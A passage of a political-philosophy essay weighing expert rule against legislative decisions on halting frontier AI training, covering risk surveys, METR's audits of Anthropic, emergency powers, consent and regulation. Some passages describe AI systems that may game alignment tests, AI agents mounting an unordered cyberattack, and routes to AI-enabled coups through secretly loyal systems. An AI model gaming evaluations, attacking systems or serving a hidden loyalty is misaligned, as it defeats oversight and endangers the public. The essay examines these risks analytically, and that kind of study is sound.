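Real experts disagree at least as much as the advisers in the example. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome that bad.

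Researchers in the survey who were asked about extinction or disempowerment specifically because people couldn't control AI gave a median answer of 10 per cent. That was higher than the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mismatch suggests that many of them hadn't worked out a careful estimate.

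Debate doesn't seem to settle the matter either. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap. In a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 22 people with opposing views tried to find out why they disagreed. The worried group forecast a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12 per cent.

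These forecasts are from 2022 and 2023, and AI has since advanced faster than either side of the tournament expected. This counts against the sceptics' judgement about AI progress, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely, because a forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that people will control it.

The disagreement also limits how much power the danger could justify. Assuming that *k* is 0.8, if the superforecasters are right, an expert government that raised the chance of permanent tyranny by half a percentage point would do more harm than good even if it removed the danger completely. A legislator who gives equal weight to the 10 per cent estimate and to practically zero should put the danger at about 5 per cent. If the halt removes three-tenths of that, it lowers *p* by 1.5 points and is worth imposing only if it raises *t* by less than 2 points.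 For someone who fully trusts the 10 per cent estimate, the limit is almost 4 points.

New evidence could bring the experts closer together, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether the models are safe or have merely learned to do well on the tests. Even so, Cotra reports that a recent series of incidents has convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon.

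### Can anyone check the experts?

A legislator who can't judge the evidence could still rely on experts if independent people had checked their work. For AI companies, the closest thing to such a reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models and has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its systems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of these reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about the model's use provided little evidence about the overall risk.

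Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low. Their best guess in October was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they thought the company's evidence was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR kept all the review's conclusions.

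METR had far better access for its next assessment, published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

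Supporters of the halt could use this estimate, because faster progress leaves less time to find out whether each new model is safe. But they couldn't show legislators most of the evidence behind it. According to a note at the beginning of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

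That may be a good reason, since a published recipe for training models faster would help reckless developers too. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much that influenced the redactions without seeing what the company removed. Even full publication might not settle the argument, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

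Anthropic had also been more reassuring in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

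Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them.

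METR's published criticisms are good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Secrecy also varies, and the four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions that METR noted. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator who depends on a company's permission can't keep checking the company once that permission ends.

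A board that could overrule the legislature would be even harder to check. Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down danger, but the board's power would depend on the danger, so it would have a reason to exaggerate it. The board would also control the evidence. It would have a legitimate reason to keep evidence secret if that evidence could help someone build a dangerous model, and it could give the same reason to hide a mistake. Outsiders would then be unable to tell whether the board was right 80 per cent of the time or half the time.

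### When the response does the harm

Response risk is the risk that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do serious harm. Cremer and Kemp, who first made their argument in a 2021 version of *Democratising Risk*, think existential risk researchers have neglected it, although climate scientists routinely take it into account. For instance, governments could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war then stopped the spraying for long enough, temperatures would rise very fast, probably with catastrophic results.

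Cremer and Kemp's main political example is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack, and to build up unprecedented secrecy around its military and intelligence agencies. They argue that this made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. The claim about safety is hard to test, because we can't know how the Cold War would have gone without these changes. But the president still has the power to launch, more than three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed.

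Kemp and Cremer use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority. Congress passed the Patriot Act just 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them and helped it build a vast surveillance network. Kemp and Cremer also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. They note that mass panic is largely a myth, but that elites do panic in disasters and exploit them.

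The disaster study shows only a correlation, which may exist because badly run governments both rely on emergency powers and let more people die. A more basic problem with using this evidence against expert rule is that most of it concerns *c*, the term that almost disappears when extinction is at stake. The Patriot Act led to serious abuses, but Americans have voted the governing party out of the White House several times since. An abuse of power must be very hard to reverse to affect the comparison much. The Roman Republic and Weimar Germany are better examples, because emergency rule helped to destroy both. Even so, the Nazi regime lasted only twelve years, and a permanent tyranny would have to survive the kinds of events that ended earlier ones.

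The harm could also include a war. Cremer and Kemp point to Bostrom's argument that a country developing a technology capable of causing extinction, outside any international control, would commit an act of aggression that could justify a pre-emptive strike. An official who was certain that a foreign laboratory's next model would kill everyone might bomb its data centres. If the other country had nuclear weapons, the bombing could start the kind of catastrophe he wanted to prevent.

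### What would make a tyranny permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last longer than earlier totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died and successors less committed to the old methods took over. It also mattered that people in totalitarian countries could see that life was better elsewhere. A world government would have no foreign enemies or freer neighbours, and Caplan thinks future technology might solve its problem of succession, for example by keeping leaders alive much longer or identifying disloyal people early.

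Caplan guesses that a totalitarian world government has a 5 per cent chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. Caplan admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork, and they are no better founded than most estimates of extinction from AI. But they suggest that a halt in one country would add little to *t* while other countries remained free, and that a world authority with the power to enforce a halt everywhere might add a great deal.

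Caplan wrote before anyone had to consider AI that could do the work of an army or a civil service. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection in three ways:

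- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other institutions then adopt, including the armed forces.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other people's computers.

A regime that used AI to seize power might also be able to keep it, since AI soldiers don't age or become disloyal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who himself heads an AI company, includes AI companies among those that might seize power this way.

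None of this has happened yet, and all three routes require AI that can be trusted with jobs where a mistake could ruin the plot. But Hugging Face's experience in July shows that large groups of AI agents can already carry out a cyberattack that no person ordered, so a person could plausibly order one.

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, points out that the most powerful person today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligent AI could change this, and everyone else would then keep their civil liberties only if the people controlling the AI allowed it. Dickens considers giving everyone an AI assistant and improving the assistants in small steps. No new version would be strong enough to defeat all the older ones together, so a developer who withheld a new version couldn't use it to take over.

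Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of preventing a takeover by the leading developer. It might not help at all against terrorists, who would have assistants too, and if attack is easier than defence, spreading AI around would lower *t* by raising *p*. The plan would also need an international agreement and a way to shut down developers who broke it, so even dispersing power would take a lot of central enforcement. He would rather pause AI development by treaty.

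A halt could make tyranny more or less likely, depending on whom it binds. If it stops every large training run, including the government's own, nobody gets the tools for an AI-enabled coup while it lasts. But if it stops private companies and exempts a secret military project, the government alone may have the most capable AI after two years. Officials could easily defend the exemption by arguing that someone has to study the danger and keep up with foreign rivals.

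### Bagg on dispersing power

In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that democracy is the least dangerous system available because it is the hardest for one group to capture for its own benefit. He does not claim that voters are wise. He is answering Daniel A. Bell, who thinks that a system that selects leaders for their ability, loosely modelled on China's, might cope better with problems like climate change.

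Bagg begins by observing that people already trust experts in science and in government departments. Senior scientists choose their successors and can pass on their biases, but nobody controls all of science, so dissenters can usually find somewhere to work. Most scientific findings also don't affect who gets money and power. Where they do, as in research on medicines and climate change, companies spend heavily to get the results they want. A government department is more centralised, and its decisions affect people's money and power. But elected politicians oversee it, so democratic bureaucracies are, in Bagg's words, "always only an election away from recovery".

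Bell's meritocracy would have a central government that decides who gets what, led by people who choose their own successors. Bagg thinks such a government would be extremely attractive to anyone who wanted to seize power, and easy to capture, because leaders could dismiss their opponents for lacking merit. Voters would have no way to correct this. He regards even a democratic world government as too dangerous, because no outside power could restrain it if someone captured it.

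An expert board that appointed its own members and that no majority could abolish would have the same weakness. Control over large training runs would be very valuable to AI companies, so they would have strong reason to influence the board's scientists, as drug companies do with medical researchers. A would-be dictator would have even stronger reason to control the board. An AI regulator that answers to the legislature is much more like an ordinary government department, so Bagg's argument gives little reason to fear it.

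Bagg accepts that voters are often ignorant and that rich minorities frequently get their way. He claims only that democracies recover from capture more easily than other systems do. This argument is persuasive for most political problems but less so for extinction, which nobody recovers from. He wants institutions that avoid points of no return, and a legislature that let developers build a lethal AI would cross the most final one. His argument is therefore a good reason to include *t* in the comparison, but it can't show that *t* outweighs *p*.

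### Is leaving it to the legislature any safer?

The comparison began with a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny under the legislature, but the chance could be much higher in a democracy that does nothing. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies. A legislature that leaves AI companies alone might also let one of them become powerful enough to ignore it. Suppose the chance of permanent tyranny is 6 per cent if the race continues and 4 per cent if experts impose a halt. The experts' plan would then be better even if it did nothing to prevent extinction, so long as *c* ÷ *L* was negligible.

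Opponents of the halt therefore have to count the dangers of the legislature's policy as well as those of expert rule. When the legislators voted no, they chose to let the training runs go ahead. If the advisers are right about the 10 per cent risk, that choice was an extraordinary gamble, even though it kept the status quo.

Cremer and Kemp wouldn't defend inaction either. They criticise other researchers for assuming that nobody can stop a dangerous technology, and think bans and moratoria deserve much more attention. They also expect democracies to guard well against reckless decisions, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that could kill them. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines (though not malnutrition) and are less likely to go to war, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

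But a famine starts small, so journalists can report it and voters can get angry before most of the victims have died. Extinction from AI might give no such warning, and the legislators in the example have already rejected the cautious option. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and a wider public to approve measures against catastrophe, which would make an abuse of power less likely. Their proposal wouldn't help if the public also wrongly rejected the cautious option.

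The advisers therefore have a strong argument that the legislature's policy might be more dangerous, increasing the risk of tyranny as well as extinction. But to act on this, they would need to show that their own rule would be safer, and they have the least evidence for that in the most dangerous case, where a government holds emergency powers over an AI that could replace its soldiers. Historians can study how emergency powers corrupted past governments, but no government has yet held them over such an AI.

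## Whose consent counts when the risk falls on everyone?

Most of the people advanced AI could kill live outside the country whose legislature is deciding, and people born in later centuries have no vote. Companies also began building advanced AI without asking any legislature. Yet anyone who weighs expert rule against the legislature assumes that the legislature can accept the danger on everyone's behalf. If a national vote leaves out most of the people at stake, an official who overrides it may do less wrong than he seems to.

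### Did anyone vote to build it?

Lovely argues that AI companies have already bypassed the public, writing that "No one voted for this". If AI is as transformative as Amodei believes, a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build it, but the companies ask people only how they would adjust the result. Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help revise the constitution, the set of principles it trains Claude to follow, but the company decided what to do with their answers.

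In September a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give the technology up to the government. He said he wasn't sure about that, but that some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments might be the right direction, and that it would take years. Lovely compares him to an entrepreneur who has built the first nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say in their use.

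Lovely also thinks the public would vote against building AI if asked. The evidence for this is weaker, since the CBS News poll didn't find that Americans want to stop AI development.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (not the political scientist who debated Mittiga) gives a more general reason to question the companies' position in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He thinks people with power over others have to justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to have it. Facebook's Oversight Board, for example, often makes reasonable decisions by careful procedures, but it has power over users only because Facebook chose to create it. Lazar argues that the right to govern must come from the governed, through democratic procedures. He calls this right authority, though most philosophers would call it legitimacy. AI companies that train models to behave well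 have addressed only what their power is for. Lazar also complains that they settle safety questions by themselves and out of public view.

For Lazar, governing means setting and enforcing the rules of a community or institution. A company does this when it decides what its model will refuse to do for users. But exposing people to danger isn't the same as governing them. A chemical plant doesn't govern the town downwind, even though the residents have good reason to object to its fumes. Lazar's argument therefore supports giving users a say in Claude's rules more clearly than it supports giving everyone a say in whether Anthropic trains the next model.

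*Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) argues that the public should decide whether companies may pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. AGI would match or exceed the median human at every cognitive task, so it could transform everyone's work and politics. Lazar and Pascal mention human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. They think asking the public for input isn't enough, because the company still decides which questions to ask. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Zhang, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) describes exercises like Anthropic's more favourably, as promising first steps, and proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" with milestones towards more meaningful democratic control.

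### Does the absence of a law count as permission?

The companies can reply that they don't need a vote. In a free country people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and nobody asks voters before opening a factory or publishing a book. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley points out that democracies also limit what majorities can impose. Most Americans are Christians, but they can't vote to make everyone else go to church. If every invention that might change society needed a majority's approval, voters could block harmless ones just because they disliked them.

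This is a good reason to let people run their own lives, but a much weaker reason to let them endanger other people's. Nobody may operate a nuclear reactor without a licence or sell a new drug before regulators approve it. But legislators created those requirements by passing laws, and they haven't passed one for training AI models. Lovely's argument is therefore more convincing as a demand for such a law than as proof that the companies have broken a democratic rule. It does show that defining departures from democratic procedure in terms of binding decisions is too narrow, because people can lose control of their future without anyone giving them an order.

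The companies can also say that elected governments had the chance to stop them and declined. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ruled out a pause, arguing that China wouldn't pause too, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, and Congress hasn't regulated AI, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

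Bessent serves an elected president, so his refusal has some democratic weight. But Congress hasn't necessarily decided against a law just because it hasn't passed one, and the companies may have influenced its inaction. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses tech companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Congress may also act soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that Democrats could push through a bill after they take control in January.

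In the example of the halt, the developers have a better defence than real American companies, because the legislators heard the warning and voted to let the training runs continue. The official who wants to impose the halt can't easily use Lovely's argument against the developers. Even if it's wrong to gamble with people's lives without a mandate, he needs a mandate to close data centres. Stopping someone from endangering others usually takes less justification than endangering them, but the official would be using the state's power to impose a halt the legislature has just rejected.

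### Building alone and stopping alone

A company that stops its own training runs doesn't bypass anyone, though it may leave other people worse off, such as patients waiting for new medicines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. But although people normally have a right not to be killed by a company, patients don't normally have a right to make one develop a drug.

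Letting each company decide for itself also favours the least cautious, because it takes only one company to create the danger. Suppose that five companies are each about to train a dangerous model, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, if their mistakes are independent, and closer to 10 per cent if they all rely on the same flawed tests.

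In November 2026 Anthropic showed how little one company can achieve by holding back. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No safety incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

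In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) reports that the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities in his group's model is only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic was delaying one training run while the rest of its research continued. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks is half of a three-month lead over a rival but very little compared with the time safety research may need.

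Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock based their estimates on a model from Lifland's group, so their figures don't independently confirm his. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might give an extra year or two, but they conclude that these proposals wouldn't provide that much time.

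Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when he thinks the driver should stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, responds to such calls by saying that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But that leaves Anthropic to decide when to stop, on behalf of everyone who would die if it decided wrongly. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and says the company isn't clearly on track to align superintelligence.

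Amodei thinks the government should be able to block dangerous training runs under a well-defined procedure. Lifland expects officials would often have to make contested judgements, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. If Congress wrote such a procedure into law, officials could restrain every American company without overriding a vote.

### Asking a court to stop development

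Some opponents have sued rather than wait for Congress. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment, and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to civilisation. The nonprofits also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat.

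According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits claim that recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence are already unlawful. No court had ruled on this when that report appeared, and none of the companies had filed a response.

In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The company then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states want a court to ban OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

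A judge who stopped the companies would be using power that elected legislators had given to the courts, and California's legislators could change the law if they disagreed. This is a much better democratic basis than an official's own conviction. But legislators wrote the unfair-practices law for ordinary business disputes. The more a judge had to stretch it to cover possible human extinction, the more the judge would resemble the regulator who shuts down AI under a statute about household appliances. The plaintiffs' case fits existing law more easily where it concerns harm that has already happened, such as AI agents attacking government websites. Extinction is still a forecast, and a judge is no better able than a legislator to tell which experts are right about it.

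### Should people in other countries have a say?

A Californian court or the US Congress would be deciding for people in Nigeria and Japan as well, although the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. Democratic theorists call the question of who belongs in the electorate the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because someone must first decide who may take part.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, describe the two most prominent answers. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects or might affect should have influence or representation in it. Under the all-subjected principle, the decision belongs to everyone it binds or coerces. The two principles give very different results for AI.

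| Decision | Who has a claim to a say if being affected is enough | Who has a claim to a say if only being subjected counts |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators ban large training runs | Everyone, because the ban changes both the danger and the arrival of new medicines | People under that country's law, including the developers |
| Legislators let the runs continue | Everyone, because a rogue model could kill them | Probably nobody abroad, because the decision doesn't order them to do anything |
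| A company decides what its model will refuse to do | Users, and anyone they could harm with the model's help | Users in every country, if Lazar is right that companies govern people through design |

The all-affected principle often seems to include too many people. Almost any large decision could affect someone abroad, so foreigners would need a say in most of what a country does. Giving people more influence where they have more to lose could limit this, but someone would have to measure each person's stake. Extinction avoids that problem because everyone alive would lose their life. It is therefore about the strongest possible case for giving everyone in the world a say.

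The all-subjected principle has a stranger result. Foreigners would have a claim to a vote if a legislature fined them, but might not if it exposed them to a 10 per cent chance of death. A defender can answer that people have rights against serious harm whether or not they can vote. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State, and required controls on the smelter. The farmers needed protection from the fumes, and they could get it without a vote in Canadian elections. The defender's answer works when somebody can enforce the right, but no tribunal could compensate anyone after extinction.

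According to Schmidt and Barrett, some theorists think that both principles lack a foundation, and that we should first ask why democracy is valuable. On Kolodny's view, it protects people from being placed below others. If a company can gamble with a Nigerian woman's life and she can't influence or escape it, the company seems to place her below it, even if it never gives her an order. Her own government would do the same if it gambled with her life without letting her vote. Seth Lazar made a similar point in an interview with Imbue (2024). He questioned whether an unaccountable executive in a distant country should decide how people use AI, and added that even decision-makers from their own country need the proper authority.

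So the legislature that rejected the halt couldn't consent to the danger on behalf of the whole world, which is a serious objection to treating its vote as final. But an official who overrode it wouldn't have the world's consent either. People in a country with few doctors might think faster medical progress was worth some risk, and he would have no more right to decide for them than the legislators had. He could find out what other countries wanted by asking their governments to negotiate a treaty, or perhaps by supporting a global citizens' assembly. Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary anyway, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and the United States isn't many years ahead of China.

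### Can people who don't exist yet have a claim?

People who will live in later centuries can't take part in any treaty or assembly. Schmidt and Barrett discuss institutional longtermism, the view that we should often give significant weight to institutions' very long-term effects. They cite an estimate that even if humanity never leaves Earth, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁴, or roughly 10,000 for each person alive today.

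Present and future people might want different things from the halt. A two-year delay in curing a disease would kill some people who are alive now. Someone born in 2200 would have the cure either way, but would exist only if humanity survived. A legislature that answers only to the living therefore has a reason to accept more danger than future people would want.

It's harder to say that future people have a claim to representation. They seem to be affected by today's decisions, but Schmidt and Barrett note that the non-identity problem may count against this. A policy as large as the halt would change when people met and had children, so whether it happened would determine who exists in 2200. None of those people could complain that they would have been better off under the other policy, because they would never have been born under it. If everyone died, there would be no future people to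 complain.

Future people may not be subject to today's decisions either. Ludvig Beckman, whom Schmidt and Barrett discuss, argues that present governments can't rule future people, because those people can repeal the laws they inherit. His argument is convincing for a tax or a two-year halt to AI development. It fails if today's government creates a permanent tyranny or gives power to an AI system that nobody can remove, because future people could never reverse that decision. They would then be subject to it, which gives them their clearest claim against people today.

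Schmidt and Barrett see a conflict between longtermism and common theories of legitimacy. A government may lack legitimacy if it pursues aims its citizens haven't consented to, voted for or found acceptable, and most citizens don't share longtermists' priorities. Preventing extinction also protects people alive now, so a government can justify it to present voters, which reduces the conflict. Schmidt and Barrett also cite a survey in which most lay people and legal professionals thought the law should protect future people much more than it does.

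A longtermist could instead extend Mittiga's argument to claim that the size of the future makes emergency measures legitimate. Schmidt and Barrett think most theorists would reject this. Many accept that a state can lose its legitimacy by acting very unjustly, but few think it can gain legitimacy just by doing enough good. The future will also be at stake for as long as humanity exists, so this emergency would never end. Schmidt and Barrett warn that a permanent emergency would increase the risk of totalitarian rule, which longtermists have a strong reason to avoid.

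One could also argue that a state needs to be legitimate to future people too. Representing them might then be part of democracy rather than a limit on it. But nobody can ask future people what they want, so their representatives would have to guess.

### Would their representatives escape democratic control?

Gregory and Maheshwari, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, deny that democracies can reform themselves in this way and remain democratic. They argue that an institution devoted to the far future would need five features:

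- Voters couldn't abolish it.
- Later majorities couldn't reverse its decisions.
- Its members would hold power because of their expertise.
- Elections, budget cuts and protests couldn't put pressure on it.
- Future people's interests would prevail when they conflicted with those of the living.

Gregory and Maheshwari imagine adding these features to a democracy one at a time. A Future Generations Council might have members appointed for life, and changing a rule on AI safety might take a 90 per cent majority. The country could still hold elections, but officials would no longer have to return to voters for approval, and citizens in 2075 couldn't undo a choice made in 2025. They conclude that at some point the country stops being a democracy. They accept that humanity's survival might be worth giving up democracy for, but they want longtermists to admit that they would be giving it up.

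A commenter on the essay replied that longtermists might want these features but don't need all of them. A safety law that an ordinary majority could repeal would still do some good while it lasted, and a government could spend a tenth of its resources on the long term while voters controlled the rest. The commenter also thinks longtermists should leave important decisions to future people, who will probably know more.

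The reply is right about most policies, including a temporary halt. But Gregory and Maheshwari identify a real difficulty, because politicians can easily abandon a body whose supposed constituents can't vote. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 to comment on bills, and never replaced the first commissioner, whose term ended in 2006. Making such a body impossible to abolish would solve this problem, but the living would then have no protection against a commissioner who was wrong or corrupt.

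### Does a flawed electorate justify expert rule?

If a legislature's vote shouldn't count because billions of people had no say in it, the remedy is to give more people a say. When women couldn't vote, the solution was to let them vote, not to put experts on women's interests in charge. Handing the decision to a few dozen scientists would leave even more people without a say.

The most direct remedy, at least for people in other countries, is to include them in the decision. That requires a rule about who takes part, a way to combine their views, and a way to make powerful states accept the result. It doesn't guarantee a halt, since a worldwide vote might go the same way as the national one.

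Trustees make more sense for people who can't speak for themselves, just as small children have parents or guardians to decide for them. Foreigners can speak for themselves, so appointing trustees to decide for them would need a further justification, such as a lack of time to ask them. Trustees for future people would need a clear duty and someone who could dismiss them for neglecting it. Even then, nobody could be sure that the trustees were defending future people's interests rather than their own opinions. Letting them delay a bill or force a second vote would be safer than giving them a veto.

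Letting experts decide requires the most justification, because its defenders would have to show that experts understand the interests of the people left out, will act on them, and do both much more reliably than an expanded electorate or a trustee would. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that problems about the far future may be so hard that nobody is very competent to solve them. In that case, a large and varied group might do better than specialists. Gregory and Maheshwari disagree, and point out that an AI safety researcher understands the technical risks better than an average legislator does.

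AI safety researchers are probably right about technical risks, but the legislators were also deciding how much danger to accept in return for earlier medicines and more jobs. The researchers have no special knowledge of how a Nigerian patient, or someone born in 2200, would make that choice.

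## Can governments act fast enough without leaving democratic control?

Overriding the legislature fails Mittiga's necessity test if somebody with democratic authority could have dealt with the danger in time.

The US Congress provides the best recent evidence that legislatures are too slow. In mid-September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

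Some of these failures are weak evidence of what a majority wanted. Senator John Kennedy tried to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had to press congressional leaders to hold a vote on a bill that both parties could support (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

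A legislature doesn't have to be fast in an emergency if it has already decided who may act.

### Letting an expert agency decide

Legislators can set a goal in law, give an agency powers to pursue it, and leave the individual decisions to the agency's staff. In Britain, for example, an elected minister sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. In extreme circumstances the government can take control of interest rates, but its order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days.

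The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without visibly slower growth or higher unemployment. This was only a correlation, and countries whose voters hate inflation may be more likely to make their central banks independent. Independence also doesn't prevent large mistakes. British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, when the Bank of England's target was 2 per cent. Everyone could see from the monthly figures that the Bank had missed its target, but no such figure would show that an AI regulator was failing to prevent extinction.

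Nuclear regulators are a closer comparison, because they also try to prevent rare disasters. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It didn't need a vote in Congress, because Congress had already given it the power to do so.

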